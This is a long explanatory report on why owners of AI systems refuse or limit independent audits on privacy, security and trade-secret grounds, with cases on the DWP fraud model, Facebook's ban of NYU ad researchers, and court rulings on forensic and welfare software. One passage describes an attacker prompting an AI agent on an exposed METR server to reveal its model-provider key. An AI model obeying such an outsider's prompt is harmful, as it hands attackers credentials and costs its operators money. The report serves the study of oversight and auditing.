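# Privacy, Security and Confidentiality as Grounds for Refusing AI Audits, and Tiered Access for Auditors

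## What auditors need to see and why owners refuse

In an independent audit of an AI system, people the owner does not control examine the system or the owner's claims about it. The owner is the company or public body that holds the system and decides who may inspect it. Public bodies use AI to flag suspicious benefit claims, lenders use it to score applicants, and a few companies build general-purpose models that many other businesses rely on. Outsiders want to know whether these systems work and whom they hurt. Owners hold most of the evidence, and they often withhold some or all of it on grounds of personal privacy, security or trade secrets.

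"Audit" has several meanings in this field. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) says that aerospace certification requires an audit to have external auditors, a traceable process run against a standard, and tests at the same level as the fault. AI audits often don't meet these conditions. For the most capable models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside experts to use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against standards. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), the researcher Deb Raji instead meant journalists, academics and civil society groups with no contract with the company, some of whom companies have fought with anti-hacking charges or civil suits. These outsiders can study what a system does in public, but an auditor who needs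 internal records cannot start without the owner's consent or a law that overrides it.

### Showing an auditor is not publishing

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to screen requests for advances, which are repayable sums available to new claimants of the benefit Universal Credit while they wait for their first regular payment. In its official record of the tool, the DWP describes it as a supervised binary classifier, meaning that it learned from past cases to label requests as high risk or not. A caseworker then decides on the high-risk requests.

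In July 2023 someone asked the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits the department's accounts, for the papers it held on this model, including the results of bias tests. The NAO refused in *DWP use of AI to prevent fraud* (2023), explaining that the department had supplied the material in confidence and solely for the audit. It said that if it released the papers, other bodies, which already regularly challenge the extent of its access rights, would take "a minimalist approach" to its requests. Although the NAO has statutory powers, it withheld the papers partly to protect its future access to such material, and gave the public its conclusions instead.

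A second watchdog, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, visited the department and saw classified information about the model. The IMA (2026) reported only that nationality, "or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". But the DWP's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), shows that the model referred non-UK nationals for checks more often than UK nationals. Both statements can be true, because other inputs may correlate with nationality, but readers of the IMA's statement cannot tell whether it checked for this.

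In *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal restated the rule that a disclosure under freedom of information law is made to the whole world and cannot carry conditions. An auditor's access, however, can be subject to conditions on who sees the material, where they see it, and what they may take away. So a ground for withholding information from the public does not automatically justify refusing an auditor.

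### Three kinds of access

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the advances model treats older claimants unfairly. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. The auditor could submit invented requests that differ only in the claimant's age and count how many the model marks as high risk. White-box access adds the internals, such as source code or the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its output. The auditor could then trace how much age, or something correlated with age, changes the score. Outside-the-box access covers the documents, logs, training data and staff connected with the system.

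*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) introduced the last of these terms and classifies source code under it rather than with the internals. It is therefore better for an access agreement to list the items than to name a category.

Auditors need outside-the-box access in this example because part of the department's assessment comes from caseworkers' decisions, so testing the model with invented requests could not have revealed the pattern the department found. The assessment compares groups on two measures: how often the model marks a group's requests as high risk, and how often a caseworker then confirms that the marked requests were fraudulent. For each measure, the department divides one group's rate by that of a comparison group and calls the result notable if it falls outside the range from 0.80 to 1.25. If a group is high on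 the first measure but not on the second, the model is sending its members for checks that turn up no extra fraud. The department found this pattern for non-UK nationals and, as the NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* specifies, for claimants aged 45 and over.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. The US telecommunications agency NTIA accepts in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough to test for unlawful discrimination, but that estimating the damage from malicious use of an advanced model may require much more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, regardless of its internals. Casper and colleagues argue that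 black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

### What each ground protects

Privacy protects the people in the records. NTIA gives the example that auditing a lending model for discrimination might require personal data about loan applicants. The DWP's records cover more than 20 million people. The First-tier Tribunal distinguished benefit fraud, whose cost taxpayers share, from the harvesting of personal data by criminals, where the loss falls on the person whose data is taken and the businesses through which the criminal uses it. Privacy is a stronger ground for refusing access to raw records than to statistics drawn from them.

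Security covers several harms that call for different precautions. One is theft of the weights, since anyone with a copy can run the model without the owner's safeguards. Another is misuse of dangerous details. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers already withhold particulars of how someone might use a model to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, and they regard much of this confidentiality as legitimate. A third is gaming of the system. In a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* page, a UK minister declined to publish trial results for the advances model because they held "information that fraudulent actors could use to defraud the benefit system". This is a reason not to publish the results, but it doesn't justify withholding them from an auditor who keeps them confidential.

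Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. A Russian-language summary of the story, *Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic*, adds that the companies worried auditors might take technology to rivals. It also reports researchers' main objection, that the information a company considers a trade secret is often what reveals a model's risks. If the researchers are right, a rule that lets owners remove trade secrets from audit reports would also let them remove findings about those risks.

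### The auditor as a security risk

Owners have reason to worry about letting outsiders in. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, often before release, has published an account of its own lapses (METR, 2026). In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that was meant to sit behind a Google login. A fault in the app silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker prompted an agent to reveal its key for a model provider, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely involve heavy usage, and because the developer had granted the credits for free, so nothing capped the spending.

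In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, began probing METR's public services, making heavy use of AI agents. Around the same time, METR had exposed a database query tool with a bug that could let outsiders reach unpublished evaluation data. The database also contained some output from sensitive models by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had interacted briefly with the tool, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything non-public.

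METR ordinarily sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and prefixes documents and chat channels with the level. At the most restricted end of this scale, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, what it can do and when the evaluation will happen. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR also warns staff that confirming they lack access to something gives information away, and it keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

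An owner could fairly cite all this when setting terms for an auditor, but it is a weaker reason to refuse access. The thief in March reached only public models because the researcher whose server failed held no other keys. In May the separation broke down because private data had ended up in the wrong database. Both incidents are reasons for strict rules on where an auditor keeps keys and data.

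Outsiders other than auditors also leak. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord chat gained access to a restricted model, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. By then, Anthropic had given about 40 companies access to the model. An owner that shares a model this widely for business or defensive reasons has already accepted some risk of leaks, so it needs to explain why an auditor would be worse.

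### How a justification obstructs

Outright refusal is the easiest form to recognise. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic would not let the UK's AI Security Institute test new models, though by December the institute had published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Governments also refuse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office declined to give a nonprofit key documents on the government's voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit.

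An owner can also agree to an audit but limit its scope. OpenAI invited the evaluator Apollo Research to place six people inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in December that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *Sicherheitsprüfung bei OpenAI* (2026), a German report on the dispute, adds that Meinke hinted that the "employee-like access" had not materialised. OpenAI calls the complaint a mischaracterisation. Outsiders cannot determine who is right without the written terms. This is a common problem because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, developers usually grant access through one-off contracts that the public seldom sees.

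Owners can also limit an audit by restricting how long it lasts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation into why AI agents misbehaved could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to rerun the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Three days would be too short for this work, even if the owner allowed all of it.

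Inspection terms can make an audit impractical even when auditors have broad scope and ample time. The Russian-language summary of the Reuters story says two terms are under consideration. Company staff would watch the auditors, and auditors could not work for several competing laboratories at once. Both terms address a real concern about secrets. But staff may speak less freely to auditors when colleagues are watching, and few organisations can audit a frontier model, so a ban on working for rivals could leave an owner with very few auditors to choose from.

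The last form is redaction of the finding itself. In February 2024 the DWP analysed the advances model and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the version campaigners obtained hid which age groups and nationalities fared worse, and whether disabled people did. Officials said this was to stop people gaming the system. In July 2025 the DWP published the direction of the disparities for age and nationality. The later figures cover a different year, and circumstances may have changed, but it is hard to see why this information would have helped fraudsters in one year and not in the next.

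### Four questions for any refusal

To judge a refusal, we can ask whether the risk is real, whether the restriction addresses it, whether a narrower measure would do, and who decides. The Hurfurt case is a good one to apply these questions to because a tribunal read the withheld text. In April 2022, Jake Hurfurt asked the DWP for the data protection impact assessments for its AI fraud tools. In these documents, an organisation weighs the risks that its data processing poses to people. The department refused, saying that disclosure would help criminals.

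The law requires a causal link between disclosure and a harm that is "real, actual and of substance", and a significant chance that the harm will occur. As evidence, the department cited the convictions of two gangs that had made false claims. The tribunal noted that nothing suggested either gang had used knowledge of how the department processes data, but it still accepted the risk, reasoning that criminals adapt to what they learn and can piece together fragments of information. This is rather weak support, although the tribunal also heard evidence in private.

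At first, the department withheld more than the security risk justified. Its assessments mixed risks to its systems with risks to claimants' rights, and it blacked out both, although hiding how it scored a threat to claimants' privacy does little to stop a fraudster. On the second day of the hearing, its counsel offered to release the data protection risks wherever they could be separated from security matters. The department then released the risk scores in all five documents and most of the document on the advances model. It could have redacted less from the start, but it took two years and a hearing to get this material released. The tribunal thought that separating the two kinds of risk in the remaining text would leave only meaningless fragments.

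The tribunal declined to give the department's own opinion significant weight but still dismissed the appeal in March 2026. It upheld most of the secrecy, after the department had given up the part it could not defend. The department's entry in the government's public register of algorithms gets no similar independent check. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counts 17 fields in that entry with redactions under the same crime exemption and finds no route of complaint. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, sees a risk of departments "marking their own homework".

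The tribunal was judging release to the public. Applying the same four questions to a refusal to show an auditor should produce answers that favour access more often, because an auditor under a duty of secrecy poses a smaller risk. The tribunal cited NAO audit as one of the mechanisms that hold the department to its duties, while the NAO had refused publication to protect its audits. Both positions are defensible, but together they leave the public relying on what the auditor was able to see.

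None of the four questions concerns motive, but there are grounds for suspecting that some refusals are pretexts, meaning that the stated reason is not the real one. Van Loo's *Privacy Pretexts* (2022) collects cases in which technology and financial companies cite customers' privacy to keep out competitors and regulators. Neil Richards describes defendants who invoke European data protection law to avoid handing over evidence in lawsuits, and a US Federal Trade Commission official raised the possibility of pretext when Facebook shut out a New York University advertising study. But Van Loo also concedes "an element of truth" in most such claims, which is why intent is so hard to prove. Sincere and cynical owners can write the same refusal letter, the owner holds the internal messages that might reveal the difference, and one decision can have several motives. It is easier to establish which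 question the auditor could not answer, whether contractors or customers already had the same material, and whether the owner later released it without the harm it had predicted.

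## Facebook and the New York University advertising study

Facebook's dispute with researchers at New York University (NYU) is among the best-documented cases of an owner citing privacy to block an outside study. Both sides published their reasons, and the regulator whose order Facebook had invoked responded publicly. A month later, an unrelated error in Facebook's data for academics showed the danger of relying on data that an owner chooses to supply.

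### What the extension collected

In 2017, people could see a political ad on Facebook only if Facebook showed it to them. Journalists at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, built a browser extension that let volunteers share the ads they saw. The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021) reports that Facebook blocked the tool from collecting targeting information in 2019, and that NYU researchers took over the project. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy's team launched its own extension, Ad Observer, in March 2020. By then Facebook had a public archive of political ads, the Ad Library, but it didn't show how advertisers had chosen their audiences.

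Ad Observer copied the ads on a volunteer's screen, along with Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing them, and sent both to NYU. About 16,000 people eventually installed it. *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy* (Edelson, 2021) gives "married men" and "African-American culture" as examples of the audience labels the tool could reveal. The team published its results on a website, the Ad Observatory, which took most of its data from the Ad Library and added the volunteers' ads.

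The team used the volunteers' ads to check the archive and found that more than 100,000 political ads were missing from it. Some advertisers declare that their ads are political, and Facebook tries to identify the rest. Edelson told The Markup that Facebook caught about 90 percent of the undeclared ones, which she called "pretty good", but that still left out a great many ads. In Scientific American's *How Facebook Hinders Misinformation Research*, she and McCoy made the broader claim that Facebook missed about 10 percent of all political ads. They also found that Facebook deliberately left out whole categories, such as ads from organisations it classed as news publishers.

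### From the letter to the ban

Facebook raised objections in the summer of 2020. On 16 October, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, it sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter. McDermott's *Facebook Takes Aim at NYU Web Scrapers* quotes the letter's central claim, that scraping tools, which collect data from websites in bulk, are not allowed "no matter how well-intentioned". Facebook gave the team 45 days to stop using the extension and delete the data. The deadline passed on 30 November, and the two sides kept talking.

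On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented Edelson and McCoy, said this happened hours after Edelson told the company they were studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol.

The extension went on collecting ads from volunteers after the ban. But the researchers could no longer download Ad Library data in bulk or use CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking popular public posts, because both required Facebook accounts. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got their data through the project also lost access. The team had found the gaps by comparing volunteers' ads with the archive at scale, and it could no longer do this for new ads.

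### Facebook's case for the ban

Before the NYU dispute, an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had used a personality quiz on Facebook to gather data on millions of people, including the quiz-takers' friends, and the data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle the resulting investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and in 2019 it accepted a consent decree, a binding settlement that required it to run a privacy programme. Carroll (2021) reports in *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* that a Facebook spokesman cited the fine when defending the NYU ban. Carroll, who had taken Cambridge Analytica to court, thought the comparison misleading because Kogan's app was deceptive and the NYU tool was not. But Carroll also notes that Facebook had approved Kogan's app as a research tool. After misjudging Kogan so badly, Facebook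 had some reason to ban all scraping rather than decide which scrapers it could trust.

Clark (2021), writing for Facebook in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, complained that the researchers had programmed the extension to evade Facebook's detection systems. Clark also complained that it gathered usernames, links to user profiles and targeting explanations, some of which were not public, and that it collected data about people who had neither installed it nor agreed to take part. The last complaint rests on the sound principle that volunteers can agree to share their own information but cannot consent for other people whose names appear on their screens. Kogan's quiz had violated the same principle.

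Facebook also faced a real legal risk. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the FTC, argued that even a carefully tested outside tool can go wrong, and that the settlement made any leak far more dangerous for Facebook. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook’s FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* argued that Facebook was right on the core issue but had handled it almost completely wrong.

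### Whose data was it?

The researchers replied that the people who had not consented were advertisers. Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote in *We research misinformation on Facebook. It just disabled our accounts* that they did not collect identifying information about anyone else. Edelson's examples of these advertisers in her testimony included ExxonMobil and Biden for President. Advertisers on Facebook must have a public page, and Facebook treats ads as public information.

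Facebook suggested that the extension could have exposed the identities of private individuals who liked or commented on an ad. In a U.S. Senate letter (2021), Amy Klobuchar, Christopher Coons and Mark Warner answered that NYU and independent researchers had confirmed that the tool collected nothing outside the frame of the ad. They asked Facebook what evidence it had to the contrary.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had checked the extension before recommending it to users. Its log, *Documentation of Privacy Review for AdObserver*, records reviews of the code and consent screens in September 2018 and October 2020. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* reports that the tool did not collect personal posts or information about friends, and that volunteers shared demographic details only if they chose to. Mozilla was defending its own recommendation, so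 it was not neutral. However, the source code was public, so Facebook could have pointed to any part that captured private people's data. Clark's post lists types of data but does not identify any such code.

### The regulator's reply

Clark had written that Facebook acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". Two days after the ban, Samuel Levine, acting head of consumer protection at the FTC, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to correct the impression that the order had required the ban. Levine (2021), in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, explained that the order allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He complained that Facebook's general counsel had promised "timely, transparent communication" only the week before, yet the agency had received no notice that Facebook would publicly invoke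 the order. He hoped Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

Levine wrote that settling individual disputes between Facebook and outsiders was not the agency's role. He did not find that privacy was a pretext or rule on whether the extension was safe. But the letter made it much harder for Facebook to argue that it had no choice.

Facebook had already conceded this point. Bartz (2021) reports that a spokesman told Wired the decree was not the reason for disabling the accounts. He said the decree required Facebook to create rules for a privacy programme, and the researchers had broken those rules. This defence is weaker, because Facebook could write an exception into its own rules, and it was also hard for outsiders to check. Global Data Review's *FTC ripped for blacking out Facebook’s privacy report* (2021) reports that the FTC redacted more than half of the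 57 pages when it released Facebook's first quarterly privacy report under the settlement.

Tromble (2021), in *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research*, accepts Chilson's point that the extension added to Facebook's legal risk. She answers that every other outside use of Facebook data also added risk, including use by the many businesses with approved access, and that the NYU tool looked like one of the least risky. Facebook could also have asked the FTC for its view before acting. The agency might not have replied, but in that case Facebook could have defended its caution more easily.

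### The data Facebook offered instead

Facebook had invited the researchers to use its Facebook Open Research and Transparency platform (FORT). Clark called the data there more comprehensive than what they had scraped. This is plausible in terms of the number of ads, since Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, offered academics targeting information for more than 1.65 million political and social-issue ads (Meta, 2021). But the data covered only the three months before the 2020 election and left out ads that Facebook had shown fewer than 100 times.

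Edelson didn't apply, mainly because of that threshold. A campaign can aim false claims about voting at very small groups, and she told Digiday in *Facebook is ‘not a researchers-friendly space’ say academics encountering roadblocks* (2021) that conclusions drawn without such ads would be "inherently skewed". Facebook had also blurred locations, so an ad aimed at people within a mile of a particular park in San Jose would appear as "San Jose (+1 mile)".

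FORT was a secure environment where researchers could study the data but could not take it away. They could run their own code and upload other data sets for comparison. These conditions are reasonable for sensitive data, though they make results harder for others to reproduce. A more basic limitation for the NYU team was that FORT held only ads that Facebook had already classified as political, so nobody could use FORT alone to find the political ads that Facebook had missed.

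The contract was another obstacle. In *Facebook's Illusory Promise of Transparency*, Papakyriakopoulos, Gorham and colleagues on a Princeton team that wanted to use FORT write that Facebook told them the agreement was "strictly non-negotiable". One clause let Facebook review drafts before publication, with the stated limit that the review was "solely to identify" confidential information or personal data (Murgia, Criddle and Murphy, 2021). King and Persily, who chaired an academic partnership with Facebook called Social Science One, stress that the partnership's agreement gave the company no right to approve publication. The Princeton researchers feared that Facebook could use the FORT clause to stop them from publishing details of ad targeting, and they withdrew. Their fear was reasonable, because the clause protects findings only if Facebook interprets "confidential" narrowly. Digiday's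 *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project* reports that the FTC's letter later undercut Facebook's argument that the terms were mandatory.

Meta later removed the limit that had deterred Edelson. According to Meta's *Updates and differences in the datasets*, a May 2022 version lowered the minimum from 100 impressions to one, added many more countries and began monthly updates. Meta had described the threshold as a privacy protection, so either it had found another way to protect users or the threshold had been stricter than necessary.

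The same document discloses errors in the data that Facebook had offered to the NYU team. The errors concern custom audiences, which advertisers build from sources such as their own customer lists. Political advertisers rely heavily on these audiences. A coding mistake had wrongly recorded their use for just under 12 percent of ads. A separate problem, affecting just under 15 percent, could leave out an audience that the advertiser had since deleted.

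### Half the users were missing

A larger error surfaced in September 2021, in data that Facebook supplied through Social Science One. The data set covered web links shared on Facebook, with counts of views, clicks and shares by age, gender, country and political leaning. It left out about half of US users, those whose political leaning Facebook could not detect, although researchers believed that it included all of them. According to Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, Facebook told researchers that the figures for other countries did not appear to be wrong.

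Academics had used the data for two years before anyone noticed the error. Feinberg reports that Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found it by comparing the data set with figures Facebook had published about what was most popular on the platform. Facebook apologised on a call with about three dozen researchers. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, said the error affected an unknown number of papers.

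Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their study, *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, on corrected data and reported the results in an addendum. The study had examined a different gap, which Facebook had disclosed: the data set excludes links with fewer than 100 public shares. People who see a false story are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other links, so the exclusion makes false news look more common than it is. In the original data, false news made up 10 percent of clicks, four times the 2.5 percent in a representative sample from the audience-measurement company Nielsen. With the missing users restored, the share fell to 7 percent, about three times the Nielsen figure.

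The main conclusion still held, and the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. This suggests a mistake rather than concealment, but either can spoil a study.

An auditor who has only the owner's data cannot detect an omission like this by examining the data more carefully, because every row can be accurate even when half the population is absent. The auditor needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a published total, a separate release or a sample that the owner did not select. For example, if volunteers send in 1,000 political ads and the auditor finds only 900 of them in the owner's archive, the archive is missing about 10 percent of political ads, assuming the volunteers' ads are typical. They may not be, since people who install a research tool differ from other users, and the NYU volunteers saw only a small fraction of Facebook's ads. But even a biased sample can prove that an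 archive is incomplete, because anyone can confirm that a particular ad is missing.

### A stronger privacy claim about Instagram

Facebook also objected to a study of Instagram, which it owns. In March 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, launched a browser add-on that copied volunteers' Instagram feeds, and about 1,500 people installed it. The group concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures that showed their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians probably reached more people if they avoided text in their posts. Facebook denied both findings.

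In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms of service and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The add-on collected pictures from people whose posts appeared in volunteers' feeds but who had never agreed to take part. Many of them would have been private individuals, so this complaint had more substance than the one about advertisers in the NYU case. AlgorithmWatch replied that its published code deleted such data as soon as it reached the group's server. But by then the data had left the volunteer's browser. Filtering it out there would have been safer, if the study could have worked that way.

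Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the issue. The group took this as a threat of legal action and closed the project on 13 July. Facebook denied threatening to sue, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, and said it had looked for ways to let the work continue.

### The four questions applied to the ban

Facebook had good grounds to worry about scraping in general, but it gave little evidence that this extension put private people at risk. The ban is even harder to justify as a response to that risk, because it left the extension running and cut off the researchers' access to data that Facebook itself provided. Facebook may have meant to punish a breach of its terms and deter others, which is a normal use of account bans, but that did nothing to protect the people whose data it said the tool was taking. Facebook's action against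 the ProPublica tool in 2019 suggests that it could have tried to block the collection directly.

Facebook could have taken narrower measures. Tromble suggests regular independent audits and security tests of research tools. Facebook could also have agreed with the team on a list of permitted data fields and checked the public code against it. In 2018 the Knight Institute proposed an exception to the terms of service for public-interest research that protected privacy, but Facebook rejected it.

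The evidence on Facebook's motive is mixed. The timing looks bad, and so does the fact that the company did not shut down similar projects, including The Markup's own. Edelson thought her team's project stood out because it published targeting data, and that Facebook had a rational economic interest in controlling that data. But the company had objected for about a year and had let eight months pass after its own deadline, so the ban was not a sudden reaction to the 6 January study.

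Facebook was the subject of the research, and it also wrote the terms, judged that the researchers had broken them and chose the penalty. The researchers' accounts were still disabled when Edelson testified to Congress in late September 2021, seven weeks after the FTC's letter. The European Union has since given researchers a legal right to seek data from large platforms, but in 2021 a group that disagreed with Facebook's reading of the law had to be willing to fight the company in court. AlgorithmWatch decided it could not take that risk against a company worth a trillion dollars.

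## Courts that weighed secrecy against inspection

Facebook judged its own dispute with the New York University researchers. In court, a system's owner has to justify its secrecy to a judge it doesn't control, and the other side can reply. Judges have weighed secrecy against inspection for DNA-matching software in New Jersey, welfare software in Spain and records of ChatGPT conversations in New York.

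### Reading 170,000 lines by hand

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and recovered two guns and a ski mask. The DNA samples from the guns did not meet the criteria for standard analysis, so the prosecution sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company. Using its program TrueAllele, the company linked Pickett to one of the guns and to the mask.

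TrueAllele reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did instead. An examiner can check a breathalyser reading against a blood test, but there is no true likelihood ratio to check TrueAllele's figure against, because the figure depends on assumptions built into the program. Pickett's lawyers therefore asked for the source code to check that the program followed its published method.

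Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, objected that the code was a trade secret and that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. He also argued that the defence didn't need it. The code had about 170,000 lines, and Perlin estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years to finish.

Cybergenetics offered an inspection on terms that the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, described in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). A defence expert could read the code at a time and place the company chose, on a computer that accepted no storage devices, while a company representative watched and cameras recorded. The expert could take notes only by hand and had to surrender them afterwards. The terms excluded anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in competing software and imposed an automatic $1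 million fine for any breach.

During negotiations the company gave up its claim to the notes, and the prosecution dropped some other conditions. But the handwriting rule and the $1 million liability remained, and the liability covered negligent as well as deliberate acts. The prosecution also wanted the defence to buy $3 million of insurance. The trial judge refused to order disclosure, noting that the expert was "welcome to come to the prosecutor's office" and take notes.

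Some of these terms addressed a real risk, and the defence's own proposal included a stand-alone computer and a ban on competitors. Other terms would have prevented a useful review. Nathaniel Adams, the defence's software expert, needed to run the code as well as read it, and to consult specialists in biology and statistics, but the terms barred him from running it or discussing it by email. The appeals court noticed that Perlin's estimate also counted against the company's offer. If reading the code takes eight and a half years, an expert who may only read it cannot finish before a trial. Inspection on the owner's premises is a common condition, and Illinois's 2026 law on AI audits also has terms for it, so it matters what inspectors may do there.

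In February 2021 the appeals court told the trial judge to order disclosure of the code, along with the design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs. A protective order would apply, letting a party inspect the confidential material within limits set by the court. The appeals court left the details to the trial judge but pointed to a model order that federal courts in northern California use in patent cases. The model order lets experts print portions of code and imposes no automatic fine. Someone who breaks a protective order may still be punished for contempt of court, but a judge decides whether there was a breach and how serious it was.

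A New Jersey defendant who wants this kind of access must show a particular need for it. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how the court could protect the company's property, and anything unusual about the case. Eighteen courts elsewhere had rejected calls for independent evaluation of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges gave those rulings little weight because those courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and on validation studies, and Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies.

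### What reviewers found in New York's program

Pickett could show a need for the code largely because experts had already examined similar software. New York City's medical examiner had developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and used it in thousands of criminal cases. After a federal judge ordered the office to produce the code, Adams found that the program did not implement the method used in its validation studies.

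FST left a DNA location out of its calculation whenever a certain sum of frequencies for that location exceeded 0.97. The program's users and readers of its published documentation had no way of knowing this. The New Jersey court concluded that these omissions had led FST to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The newsroom ProPublica obtained an order releasing the code, and the medical examiner phased the program out.

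FST had been through several validation studies, and the developers may have added the hidden step after one of them. Testing an earlier version cannot reveal a later change, and testers who see only outputs may not notice that the program departs from its description. Upturn, a group that studies the use of technology in public life, pointed out the same weakness in Pickett's case. The version of TrueAllele used on his samples was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited.

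The court's other example, a rival program called STRmix, is less convincing. The opinion's introduction suggests that analysts discovered errors in STRmix after a court forced the company to reveal its code, but later in the opinion the judges accept that testing had found the errors first. STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), the prosecutor asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the opinion "relied on incorrect information". Even without STRmix, FST is good evidence that a program can pass validation while calculating something other than what its documents describe.

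This kind of evidence is hard to get when a new type of system is challenged for the first time. The same New Jersey court had earlier set aside an order to disclose the algorithms behind a ballistics scanner because the defendant had not yet shown enough need for them. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, call this a catch-22 because a party must show what the evidence would reveal to justify requesting it, but often cannot do so without the evidence. Pickett's lawyers avoided this problem because someone else had already inspected a similar program.

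### The source code for an electricity discount

Spain cuts the electricity bills of vulnerable consumers by 35 percent, or by 50 percent for those in severe need. Suppliers check whether applicants qualify using government software called BOSCO, which connects to tax and social security records. In September 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation, asked the ministry responsible for BOSCO for the software's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the source code.

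The government's main security argument was that an attacker who studied the code might find a flaw unknown to both the ministry and its software suppliers, and could exploit it for a long time before anyone noticed. BOSCO handles information on applicants' income and disabilities, and on whether they are victims of gender violence or terrorism. An official report warned that an intruder might read or alter this data, reach other databases, or use the ministry's name in phishing attacks. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that publishing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

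On intellectual property, the government argued that the state owned the program and had the same copyright in it as any other owner of software. The ministry said that others could copy BOSCO if it released the code without a licence. The government also argued that Civio didn't need the code, because the eligibility criteria were in published law and anyone wrongly refused the discount could appeal by showing that they met them.

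Two lower courts accepted these arguments. The first thought the specification and test cases, which Civio already had, showed how the program worked and that it worked correctly. But a specification describes what programmers should build, and as FST showed, they may build something else. Civio said BOSCO had wrongly refused the discount to widows and had required large families to give consent when the law did not. An individual appeal can correct one refusal, but it is a poor way to find an error that affects a whole group, because many people will assume the computer was right and not appeal.

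In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ruled for Civio and ordered the release of the code. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) treats access to public information as a constitutional right, though not one of the "fundamental rights" in Spain's constitution. Officials cannot limit it at their discretion. Any limit must be justified and proportionate, and judges interpret limits strictly.

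The court then applied this right to computer programs that make official decisions. It held that a principle of "algorithmic transparency" obliges public bodies to help citizens understand how such programs work, and that this may require access to the source code. The obligation is especially strong when a program decides on social rights for people in need. According to Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code*, the ruling means the state cannot invoke intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny.

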